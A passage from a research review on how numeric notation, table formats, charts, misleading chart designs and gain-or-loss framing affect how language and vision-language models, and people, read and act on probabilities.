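The results on percentages and fractions matter most for probabilities. Switching between decimals and percentages made little difference, but using fractions lowered the scores of four of the five systems by 6 to 9 points. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, the only system that used a reasoning mode, though one model is not enough to show that reasoning was the cause. Fractions also appeared in a wider range of problems than percentages, so the two rows are not directly comparable. Still, converting fractions to decimals or percentages first is an easy precaution and a simple form of probability canonicalization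 (rewriting probabilities into one standard form). The test's number words were whole numbers from two to twelve, so it did not include phrases like "one in four".

Asking a question in several notations might expose any errors that notation causes. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems, treating any disagreement among three answers as a warning. The 1,200 trials produced 122 warnings, of which 121 were false alarms because the final answer was right. Three differently worded versions with the same numbers produced only 15 warnings. Under both methods, whenever at least two answers agreed, they were correct, which left almost no errors to catch. Voting across notations may do better on harder questions, but this result gives no reason to rely on it.

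### Unfamiliar digits and hidden knowledge

Models lose more accuracy when the digits themselves are unfamiliar. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil, and gave them to four large models. The models converted these numbers into ordinary digits with average accuracy between 77% and 92%, but their accuracy when calculating with them was about 66–87% lower than with ordinary digits. Naming the script in the prompt didn't help. A list matching each unfamiliar digit to a familiar one helped most. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in combining two skills the models already had, converting the digits and doing the arithmetic.

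Punctuation within numbers can also make models less accurate. When the models had to answer in the same style as the question, they did worst with numbers like 922.436,38, the usual style in much of Europe and Latin America. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this is because models often see digits separated by full stops in internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 20–60%.

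A model may also encode the size of a number without using it in its answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, seven small models were right only 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them nearly always chose the second number. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94%.

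Yuchi and colleagues then examined the small models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these states which of the two numbers in the input was larger. The probes were right 93–99% of the time, so the states contained far more information about size than the models' answers showed.

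The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probes were trained on the task and the models were given only one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Training that also rewarded better internal representations of the comparison raised it to 95%. A wrong answer about an unfamiliar notation therefore doesn't show that the model failed to represent the quantity internally. However, the test used only scientific notation with positive exponents, so it provides little evidence about very small probabilities such as 3 × 10⁻⁴.

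### Turning a table into text

A table is harder to convert than a single number because a model receives text as one long sequence. Someone has to flatten the rows and columns into text first. Take a small table of success rates for two operations. In Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, it looks like this:

```
| Operation | Success | Failure |
|-----------|---------|---------|
| A         | 75%     | 25%     |
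| B         | 60%     | 40%     |
```

In JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, each value can carry its column name:

```
{"operation": "A", "success": "75%", "failure": "25%"}
{"operation": "B", "success": "60%", "failure": "40%"}
```

CSV puts commas between the cells and is the shortest of the common formats. HTML, the language of web pages, marks the start and end of every row and cell. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) point out in *LTEM* that HTML, unlike Markdown and CSV, can also show that one heading covers several columns.

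In the original table, 60% is directly below 75%. In the text versions, other cells come between them, and in a table with 20 columns there would be 19 such cells. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TABQAWORLD* that this separation makes it harder for a model to keep track of columns.

### Which text format works best

In most tests, text format makes little difference. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, gave five models 2,000 questions with tables in Markdown and in HTML, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Scores for the two formats differed by about two percentage points or less in nine of the ten comparisons, and by four in the tenth. Step-by-step reasoning usually made a larger difference, raising scores by up to 12.6 points. The models' internal representations of the two formats differed in the early layers but became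 more similar in the deeper ones, which may explain the similar scores.

Kim and colleagues compared six formats on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,089 artificial tables. Average accuracy was between 80.8% and 81.3% for five of the formats, and 77.7% for LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science. About 60% of the tables were complex enough to need merged cells. Markdown and CSV can't represent merged cells, yet they did about as well as HTML, possibly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that two small models had answered correctly. This may have removed the questions that depended on merged cells.

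The ranking did not hold in other tests. When Kim and colleagues used real tables, LaTeX came within 0.3 points of HTML. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had found that LaTeX was the best text format for GPT-4 on complex tables.

The best format also seems to vary by model, although the evidence is thin. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 questions about tables in telecommunications standards. HTML was the best single format for most models, but two Llama models scored 0.6 and 0.4 points higher with Markdown, a difference of only three and two questions. A better reason to choose Markdown may be that it used 42% fewer tokens than HTML.

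### Tables given as images

The losses are often larger when a vision-language model receives the table as an image. In Ezzakri and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 85.6% of questions correctly from HTML and 77.2% from images, while Gemma-27B dropped from 81.0% to 53.8%. Given both versions, the models scored 85.2% and 82.0%, so the image added little to the HTML. Images also used about 11,600 tokens per table, compared with about 1,200 for HTML.

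Kwok and colleagues found the opposite in a different kind of task. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, worked through a table in several steps, filtering or sorting it and then looking at the result. On one set of questions, it was right 81.8% of the time with images and 71.2% with Markdown. It also needed fewer steps with images, so it used fewer tokens in total. On two other sets, the advantage of images was three points and one point, within the margin of error. Images may be more useful when a model can first cut a table down to the part it needs. Wu and colleagues' results fit this idea, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% on shorter tables to 13% on the longest ones with images, and from 56% to 31% with text.

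Many tables exist only as scans, which someone has to convert before a model can read them as text. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Databricks AI Research asked AI agents questions about almost a century of US Treasury bulletins. Converting the documents into structured text with Databricks' own software improved the agents' scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. That gain comes from the whole conversion, including character recognition, so it doesn't measure the effect of table format alone.

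### Looking up a value and combining several

Models have more difficulty combining information from a table than finding one entry. Qwen3-32B, the best model in Ezzakri and colleagues' test, correctly answered 94.7% of simple lookup questions, 93.3% of arithmetic questions, 81.7% of questions that required aggregating values, and 62.5% of those that combined several conditions. Its main difficulty was therefore selecting and combining the right cells rather than doing arithmetic. It also did better on small tables, answering every question about them correctly, compared with 88% for large ones.

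GPT-4o did worse on both kinds of task in Wu and colleagues' test when it was given tables as images instead of text. Its score fell from 60.3% to 43.4% on fact checking and from 38.7% to 27.6% on numerical reasoning, a loss of about 28% of its correct answers in each case. The similar losses suggest that images interfere with reading the table in the first place. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer errors in either format.

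A person preparing a table for a model can avoid some of this work by including the totals or rates needed to answer the question. Students in the experiments on joint probabilities also did better when a cell already contained the answer.

### Reading a probability and judging one

Nearly all of these tests score factual answers, such as a length, a sum or a table entry. A probability judgment also requires deciding how much weight to give each number. A model could read a 1% base rate correctly from both a sentence and a table, yet neglect it when making a judgment from one of the two formats.

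There is some evidence that skill with isolated numbers doesn't carry over to numbers in context. Ni found that Gemini 3, with little reasoning, beat GPT-5.4 on basic numerical tasks by 92.5% to 76.6%, but scored only 26.4% on school word problems, where GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%. Gemini's word-problem score is suspiciously low for a strong model, and a grading fault like the one in Atta-Duncan's test may have contributed. But GPT-5.4 also led on arithmetic set in ordinary text, by 84.8% to 77.2%.

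A direct experiment would give a model the same base rate and test accuracy in prose and in a table, ask for a probability each time, and separately ask it to repeat the numbers. If it repeated the numbers correctly in both formats but gave different probabilities, the format would have affected its judgment rather than its reading of them. Such an effect is plausible, since Li and Rui found that changing "indicate" to "compute" was enough to make models apply Bayes' rule. A table might be a similar cue because it looks like a statistics exercise.

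## Charts read by people and by vision-language models

A chart shows numbers as lengths, angles, areas or positions, which the reader has to convert back into numbers. People do this partly by eye and partly by reading labels. A vision-language model processes the image differently, so a chart that suits a person may not suit a model.

### Charts of a single probability

An icon array could show a 30% chance of winning as 100 symbols with 30 coloured. A pie chart colours a slice that covers 30% of a disc, and a bar chart fills 30% of a bar's length. Circle and triangle charts show the chance by the area of a coloured shape. Only the icon array lets a reader count instead of judging by eye, which makes it a picture of "30 out of 100".

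Areas are easy to misjudge because a shape's width grows more slowly than its area. If a chart shows a 50% chance as a small circle with half the area of the large circle around it, the small circle is 71% as wide as the large one. A reader who compares the widths will therefore mistake the 50% chance for a 71% chance.

Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2020), in *Let's Gamble*, tested whether such differences affect decisions. They randomly assigned 300 people to one of the five charts or to plain text. Each person made choices about 25 gambles, with real bonuses that averaged about $7. For each gamble, the person went down a list of 20 guaranteed payments and marked the point at which they would rather have the payment. This gives the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the person values as much as the gamble. The measure of risk-taking was

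relative risk premium = (expected value − certainty equivalent) / expected value

For example, a 50% chance of 50 points is worth 25 points on average. A cautious person who would swap it for as little as 20 points has a premium of 0.2, and a risk-seeking person who would want at least 30 points has a premium of −0.2. A premium of zero means that the person values the gamble at exactly its average.

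The median premium was 0 with icon arrays and between 0.01 and 0.03 with pies, bars and text. It was −0.05 with circles and −0.66 with triangles, so the median valuation in the triangle group was about 1.7 times the gamble's worth. Only the circle and triangle groups differed reliably from the text group.

Bancilhon and colleagues conclude that icon arrays led to the most rational decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. All the groups overvalued long shots and undervalued near-certain gambles, and these opposite errors can cancel out in a median. The fitted curves suggest that they did. At a 5% chance of winning, the icon group valued gambles at about 3.6 times their worth and the text group at about 2.8 times. At 95%, the icon group was again further off than the text group. The curves explain only about a fifth of the variation, but they give no reason to prefer icon arrays to plain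 text for this task.

In related experiments, the same researchers asked people to estimate the proportions. Their estimates were most accurate with icon arrays, followed by pies, bars, triangles and circles. People who overestimated a chance also tended to gamble more, but the correlation was only about 0.33, so misreading could account for roughly a tenth of the variation in risk-taking. Triangles led to far more gambling than circles, even though people read circles less accurately.

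### The same charts given to models

Loza and Monadjemi adapted this design for vision-language models. They showed four models the same five types of chart, with chances of winning from 5% to 100%, and asked them to state the probability. The average error was 8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12 for Qwen3-VL:8b, 13 for Gemma-4 and 20 for Granite3.2-Vision. Errors were close to zero for pie charts and about 8 points for bar charts. Given the overall figures, errors for the other three types must have averaged roughly 20 points.

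The models tended to underestimate values shown as circles or triangles and overestimate those shown as icon arrays. People read icon arrays best. They can count the coloured symbols or notice complete rows, but the models evidently did neither reliably.

In the second part of the study, GPT-4o decided whether to bet. The prize was always $100, and the price of playing varied from $10 to $100. For example, with an 80% chance of winning and a price of $60, a bet gains $20 on average, so the rational choice is to play. GPT-4o chose rationally in 80% of cases, refused good bets in 13% and took bad bets in 7%. It accepted 74.1% of the good bets and refused 84.5% of the bad ones. This caution is consistent with its tendency to read charts about 6 points too low.

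Circles and icon arrays led to better bets than pies and bars, even though the models read them less accurately. This may be partly because a bet depends only on whether the chance of winning is above or below the price. A model that reads 80% as 70% will still correctly pay $60.

This doesn't explain the poor results with pies and bars. With those charts, GPT-4o made fewer rational choices when expected returns were higher, where a small misreading should matter least. It may sometimes have mistaken the losing part of the chart for the winning part, but the study did not investigate the causes.

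| Format | People's reading accuracy | People's median risk premium | Models' readings | GPT-4o's bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 1st | 0 | Too high | More rational |
| Pie | 2nd | 0.02 | Most accurate | Less rational |
| Bar | 3rd | 0.03 | Fairly accurate | Less rational |
| Triangle | 4th | −0.66 | Far too low | Less rational |
| Circle | 5th | −0.05 | Too low | More rational |
| Text | Not tested | 0.02 | Not tested | More rational |

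The columns for people and models are only loosely comparable, since people put a price on each gamble while GPT-4o accepted or refused it. The bets come from a single, fairly old model, and the prize never changed. The charts were much simpler than most real ones, which often contain several variables and notes. The results are good evidence that the best chart for people isn't necessarily the best for a model, but they are too limited to rank charts for models in general.

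### Charts that show a range of outcomes

Forecasts and experimental results usually involve many possible values rather than a single chance of winning. The most common way to show these values is an error bar, a line that extends above and below an average, but error bars can mean quite different things.

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. A prediction interval shows how much individual outcomes vary around it. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and n is the number of measurements, the usual 95% versions are

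confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × σ / √n

prediction interval = average ± 1.96 × σ

More measurements shrink the confidence interval but not the prediction interval. With enough data, a researcher could know the average heights of men and women almost exactly, but individual heights would vary as much as before.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how people respond to each interval. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would raise the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. Renting it was therefore worth about 18 Ice Dollars to a risk-neutral person.

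With 1,000 slides of each boulder, the confidence intervals extended about one metre either side of the averages, and the two boulders looked clearly different on an axis running from 99 to 105 metres. The prediction intervals extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely on an axis running from 70 to 130 metres. Both charts showed the same data, and a reader who knew the number of slides could have worked out either interval from the other.

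Among the 1,743 participants who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated its benefit compared with those who saw prediction intervals. Redrawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis in a second experiment reduced the errors, so the narrow axis had caused part of the problem, but prediction intervals still worked better. People who saw confidence intervals also underestimated how much individual slides varied.

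Training doesn't seem to remove this confusion. In three randomised experiments, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes (*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*). Labels often don't help either. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% were unexplained. Error bars in reports on AI evaluations can be ambiguous in the same way.

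### Density plots, dots and animation

Other charts show more of the distribution than its two ends. A density plot is a smooth curve that is highest above the most likely values. A quantile dotplot shows the distribution as a small number of stacked dots. If there are 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so a reader can estimate the chance of exceeding a threshold by counting the dots above it. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, so a reader can see how often one option beats another.

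*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared these three designs with intervals containing 95% of the outcomes. The 622 participants ran an imaginary sports team. Each chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for the player in the hope of winning $3.17 million.

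The team already had a 50% chance of winning the award, so the player had to add at least 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points, to be worth the price. At that threshold, the team would score more with the player than without 74 times out of 100.

People underestimated the player's benefit with every design. When the averages were not marked, the typical error was 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. The dotplots gave the best estimates but not the least biased decisions. For decisions, density plots without marked averages did well when outcomes varied little, and density plots and intervals without marked averages did best when outcomes varied a lot.

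Kale and colleagues also tested whether marking the averages leads people to discount uncertainty. A reader might compare the distance between two marked lines and ignore how widely the outcomes spread around them. Of the 442 people who gave usable descriptions of their strategy, 62% mentioned the distance between the distributions but not their spread.

However, marking the averages made this only slightly worse. When outcomes varied little, it increased the error in estimates by 0.8 percentage points. When they varied a lot, it made estimates slightly more accurate with intervals and density plots. Its effect on decisions was also small. With widely spread outcomes and no marked averages, people paid for the player even when their chance of winning was 9.5 percentage points too low to justify the price. Marking the averages increased this bias by about 2 points.

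The spread of outcomes relative to the axis mattered more. All the charts used the same axis, so an equally valuable player produced a larger visible gap when outcomes varied a lot. People seem to have responded to the gap itself, much as they did to the narrow axis in the boulder experiment.

The evidence on animation looks mixed. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) found a benefit, and Hofman and colleagues found that animations worked much better than confidence intervals. In the sports experiment, animations were not reliably better than intervals for estimating the player's benefit. But those intervals showed the variation in individual outcomes, as did the prediction intervals that also worked well in the boulder experiment. When people judge what will happen in a single case, showing that variation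 may matter more than animating it.

All of these results come from studies of people. Loza and Monadjemi left density plots and similar charts for future work. A model may be able to state the formula for a confidence interval and still misread one in a chart, so the findings on people are a poor guide to how models will read charts.

### When a model gets both the chart and the data

Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, found that seeing a chart often helps a model even when it already has the underlying numbers. They gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet artificial datasets and asked them to describe any patterns. The three tasks involved counting clusters of points, recognising a parabola, and finding a point far from the rest.

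Each dataset came in five conditions: the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a wrong scatterplot, the numbers with the correct scatterplot, and the correct scatterplot alone. There were 100 datasets at each of four difficulty levels, and 12,000 trials in total. The blank image was a control for the effect of attaching any picture. It did not improve performance on the cluster task, so the gains there came from the content of the correct charts.

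Those gains were largest on hard problems. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the correct chart as without it, and Claude at least 1.7 times. The chart also made Claude's mistakes smaller. When Claude miscounted datasets with five clusters, it was off by more than one cluster 51% of the time with the numbers alone, but only 8% of the time with correct charts.

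Wrong charts harmed the models' answers the most. In the parabola task, the wrong chart showed a straight-line trend, and the models gave fewer than half as many correct answers as in any other condition. They also used words such as "curved" and "nonlinear" up to eight times less often, even though they still had the numbers that showed the curve. In the cluster task, the wrong chart showed a single cluster, and the models tended to answer two, whatever the true number.

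In 800 trials of the cluster task with a wrong chart, the models mentioned a mismatch between the chart and the data only 7 times. The prompt did not ask them to check for one, so they might have noticed more if asked. But an overseer who read only the answers would have had almost no warning that the chart was wrong.

*Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (Hong, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports early tests in which GPT-4 and an early version of Gemini relied on the values printed on a chart even when the bar lengths didn't match them. Models may use whichever source takes less processing. They can read an answer directly from a printed label, but finding clusters in 120 shuffled pairs of coordinates takes much more work. If this explanation is right, a model's preference depends on the task, and we can't assume that it will rely on the data over the chart.

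Giving a model the numbers along with a chart can make it do worse. When the parabola was hard to recognise, Claude did 3.7 times better with the correct chart alone than with the chart and the numbers. At the hardest level, it failed to recognise the parabola even with a correct chart, and 91% of its responses suggested an S-shaped or logarithmic curve instead. For finding a single unusual point, the chart and numbers together worked about as well as the chart alone, or better.

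Li and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. They tested two models without advanced tools on simple artificial data. A current model that can run code could calculate the clusters directly and would probably depend less on the picture. Their tasks also concern patterns rather than probabilities, but misreading a trend can easily lead to a wrong forecast.

### Misleading charts

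A chart can also mislead while showing the correct data. If a bar chart has a truncated axis that starts at 50 instead of 0, a bar for 60 is twice as tall as a bar for 55. An inverted axis puts large values at the bottom, so a line showing an increase slopes downwards. Stretching a chart vertically makes the same trend look steeper, and squashing it vertically makes the trend look flatter.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested ten models on eight misleading chart designs. For each design, they made 100 pairs of charts, with each pair showing the same data in a standard and a misleading version. They asked the models the same question about both charts, offered seven ordered answers such as "strong decrease" and "slight increase", and did not warn them that a chart might be misleading. Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models,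 altered proportions changed those of nine, and truncated axes changed those of seven.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, with significant effects for only three designs. It identified the inverted axis in 79% of the charts that had one, while the open models never did. This test measured only whether answers changed, so a model whose answers became more accurate would also have counted as misled.

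The follow-up by Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, fixed this problem by comparing both answers with the truth. Its measure is

Deception Score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the standard chart)

Each error is the distance from the correct answer on the seven-point scale. If the correct answer is 3, and a model answers 4 for the standard chart and 6 for the misleading one, the errors are 1 and 3, and the pair's score is 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the error on the standard chart keeps ordinary misreading from counting as deception.

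The study again tested ten models, some of them newer. These are the scores of four of them:

| Misleading design | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Stretched or squashed | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Two different vertical axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
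| Unsuitable chart type | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Misleading colours on a map | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Bubbles out of proportion | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Three-dimensional pie or ring | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Inverted axes misled the models by far the most, accounting for about half of GPT-4o's total and two thirds of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A model that mistakes a moderate increase for a moderate decrease is wrong by four points, so an average near 2 suggests that these models often got the direction wrong. An overall score for chart deception can therefore depend heavily on how many inverted axes the test contains.

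Altered proportions had a significant effect on only one model in the new study, compared with nine in the 2025 study. The models were mostly different, and the charts had also changed. Half of the new charts exaggerated the trend and half flattened it, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the significance test that both studies used. The Deception Scores for this design were also small, with a maximum of 0.30, so the design seems to do little harm to accuracy.

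A model can get a low score without reading charts well. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in its family, had a lower overall score than the others. It scored exactly 0 on truncated axes and double axes, apparently because it gave the same answers to both versions of every chart, which a model could do by ignoring the charts altogether.

### How people compare

Truncated axes mislead people too. Kale and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the range of the axis changed how important a difference seemed in both bar and line charts, even when a break in the axis showed readers that it did not start at zero. The boulder experiment also showed that a narrow axis can exaggerate an effect even when the chart follows ordinary scientific practice.

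Neither benchmark tested people on its charts, so the two don't allow a direct comparison of how easily people and models are misled. The 2025 benchmark adapted its questions from Lauer and O'Brien's survey of human readers but used different charts. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites other tests in which models did no better on misleading charts than untrained people. It is reasonable to expect an overseer and a model to make some of the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement about a chart is weak evidence that they have read it correctly.

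### Extracting the data before reasoning

An obvious remedy is to have the model convert the chart into a table and answer from the numbers. Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025, *Charts-of-Thought*) tested this on ordinary charts. Their prompt told the model to list the chart's values, sort them, check them against the image, and only then answer the question. They used a standard 53-question test of chart reading and redrew its charts with new data so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers.

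The average number of correct answers rose from 34.7 to 42.0 for GPT-4.5, from 42.7 to 46.7 for Gemini 2.0 Pro and from 44.3 to 50.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People had averaged 34.7 on the original test. One question asked how many months coffee had been cheaper than in December 2014. Claude answered 9 with an ordinary prompt and 12, the correct answer, after extracting the data.

Some of this gain may have come from the rest of the prompt, which included advice on "less than" and "greater than" questions. GPT-4.5 and Gemini did worse with extraction on treemaps, which show quantities as nested rectangles. Claude answered only half of the bar chart questions correctly with either prompt.

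In a 2026 study, Mahbub and colleagues had the model answer questions about misleading charts in two steps. The model first wrote a structured description of the chart, including its data values and the direction and range of its axes. It then answered using both the description and the original image. The instructions did not say that the chart might be misleading, but the description had an optional field for warnings.

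Extraction lowered the Deception Scores of eight of the ten models. GPT-4o's fell from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. Because the score is a difference, it would also fall if extraction worsened answers about standard charts, so these figures alone don't prove that the models became more accurate overall.

Inverted axes remained a problem after extraction. GPT-4o's score on them improved from 1.97 to 1.35 but was still worse than its original score on any other design. Extraction also made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B slightly worse overall, and it raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on truncated axes from 0.15 to 0.30.

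Mahbub and colleagues examined 50 misleading charts to see why the method helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sometimes Flash's description correctly stated that the axis was inverted, but its answer still followed the visible slope. In other cases the description was wrong. For one chart, it included the truncated axis but gave the wrong value for Russia, which Flash then used in its reasoning.

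Replacing the image with a table of its data works less well. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared several remedies on 305 questions about misleading charts. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 45.6% correctly from the original charts, 49.2% from extracted tables and 44.3% from charts redrawn in a standard form. On a second set of 110 charts, tables raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Extraction can fail because a list of numbers doesn't show where each one appeared on the chart. Text recognition may return "873, 2005, 721" without showing which are data, years or axis marks. The model needs the image to tell them apart, so the image can still mislead it.

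*Navigating the Mirage* therefore combines the two sources. One part of the system examines enlarged pieces of the chart, such as the axes and the legend, for known tricks, without seeing the question. Another extracts the text and numbers. A final step compares the findings and has to explain why the answer suggested by the trick is wrong. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 60.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 70.5% to 81.3% without extra training. Gemini still chose the answer suggested by the trick in 9.5% of cases, down from 19.3%.

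Training Qwen3-VL-8B for the task raised its accuracy further, to 74.4%. The training examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which probably helped, but training also raised accuracy on the second set of charts, from 35.5% to 64.6%. The system starts from a list of known tricks, so it may do less well with a new one.

None of these methods can recover a value that the model cannot read. If the model misreads an icon array showing 30% as 45%, the extracted table will contain 45%, and the later steps will treat that as data. An overseer can, however, compare the table with the chart. Supplying the original numbers is safer when they are available. In earlier research that Das and colleagues describe, GPT-4 correctly answered 87% of questions about a set of bar and line charts when it had the underlying data, and 31% when it had only the images.

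## Chances of success, chances of failure and records of past outcomes

A pie chart of a 60% chance also shows the other 40%. A sentence usually gives only one of the two figures, so the writer must choose between "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure". Psychologists call these wordings a gain frame and a loss frame. Developers make the same choice when they report an AI system's record as accuracy or as error. A list of past outcomes avoids this choice by showing both successes and failures, but readers have to work out the odds themselves.

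### Same odds, different advice

Zhang and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark from 240 invented decisions, 60 each about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. They selected and edited these from 288 that GPT-5 drafted. They presented each decision at each of four chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and worded each chance in three ways, which makes 2,880 prompts.

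In one scenario, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The success wording gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the failure wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third wording was meant to be neutral, but it still named the good outcome ("the estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%"), so the main comparison is between the success and failure wordings.

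Seven models answered each prompt in a separate query with yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 2,153 (32.4%) of the 6,644 cases with valid answers to all three wordings. Only 42 of these changes (0.63% of the 6,644 cases) were between yes and no, and the rest were into or out of "uncertain".

When the model's advice differed between the two wordings, it was usually more cautious after the failure wording. In 1,301 cases, the model was uncertain after the success wording and advised against the action after the failure wording. In another 681, it went from recommending the action to being uncertain. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes.

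| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, raises the average. The other six average about 27%, which is still large for a change that doesn't affect the odds.

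The models also scored the risk of each action from 1 to 5. The failure wording raised this score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. This may be because the models respond to the size of the printed number, which in the failure wording is "80%" when the chance of success is 20% and "20%" when it is 80%.

The three human raters thought the advice sounded riskier after the failure wording, and they also rated it more directive, at 3.55 out of 5 compared with 3.23. They found no reliable difference in how certain it sounded, although the models' own confidence scores rose by 0.35 points. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures are better evidence of an average tendency than of how a reader would judge any one answer.

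In the repeat check described earlier, wording changed the advice about 27 percentage points more often than chance variation did. The same follow-up also replaced the stiff templates with conversational messages, and recommendations changed about as often overall, in 36.8% of cases with the templates and 34.2% with the messages.

Results for individual models were less stable. With conversational messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14.1% of cases, less than half its rate in the full benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose to 32.0%. The follow-up used only 32 decisions, so I would not put much weight on either figure, but these shifts are a good reason not to rank models by the table above.

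### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested probability canonicalization on the same 32 decisions. They replaced each statement of the odds with one sentence giving both the 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and the 40% probability that it will not. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the average difference in risk scores fell from 0.36 points to almost zero.

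This result was almost guaranteed, because the success and failure wordings both turn into the same sentence and the model receives the same prompt either way. The remaining 6.7% disagreement has to come from the model's variation between runs, and it is close to the 7.1% that the researchers measured when they repeated a single wording.

The method is still useful because it works on any model without retraining. The experiment did not test the harder part, which is finding the probability in an ordinary message and working out its complement. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of full recovery, a 25% chance of partial recovery and a 15% chance of no improvement. A program that rewrites this as "60% success, 40% failure" would make the advice consistent, but it would wrongly count partial recovery as failure.

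Telling the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them, not on positive or negative phrasing, worked less well. Its recommendations still changed with the wording in 22.8% of cases, only about a third fewer than without the instruction.

The results don't show that either remedy improved the advice. The prompts omit how much the startup investment could earn or lose and how the person feels about risk, so there is no correct answer to compare with. Consistency isn't evidence of good advice either, since a model that answered "no" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

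### What a speaker's wording can reveal

Changing advice when the wording changes is not necessarily a mistake if the choice of wording is itself a hint. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Wording often hints at a speaker's expectations, because speakers tend to mention whichever quality is higher than they expected. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it started out full, and listeners who hear "half empty" are more likely to guess that it did.

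In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such guesses alone can produce a framing effect. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. Students who read that a player had made 40% of his shots rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he had missed 60% rated it at 3.42.

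Two more groups read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. The average guess was 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed", so "missed" made the player look worse than his peers. The last two groups read both figures, "made 40%" and "missed 60%", along with an earlier participant's guess. They rated the player at 5.50 when that participant had read "made" and 4.46 when that participant had read "missed".

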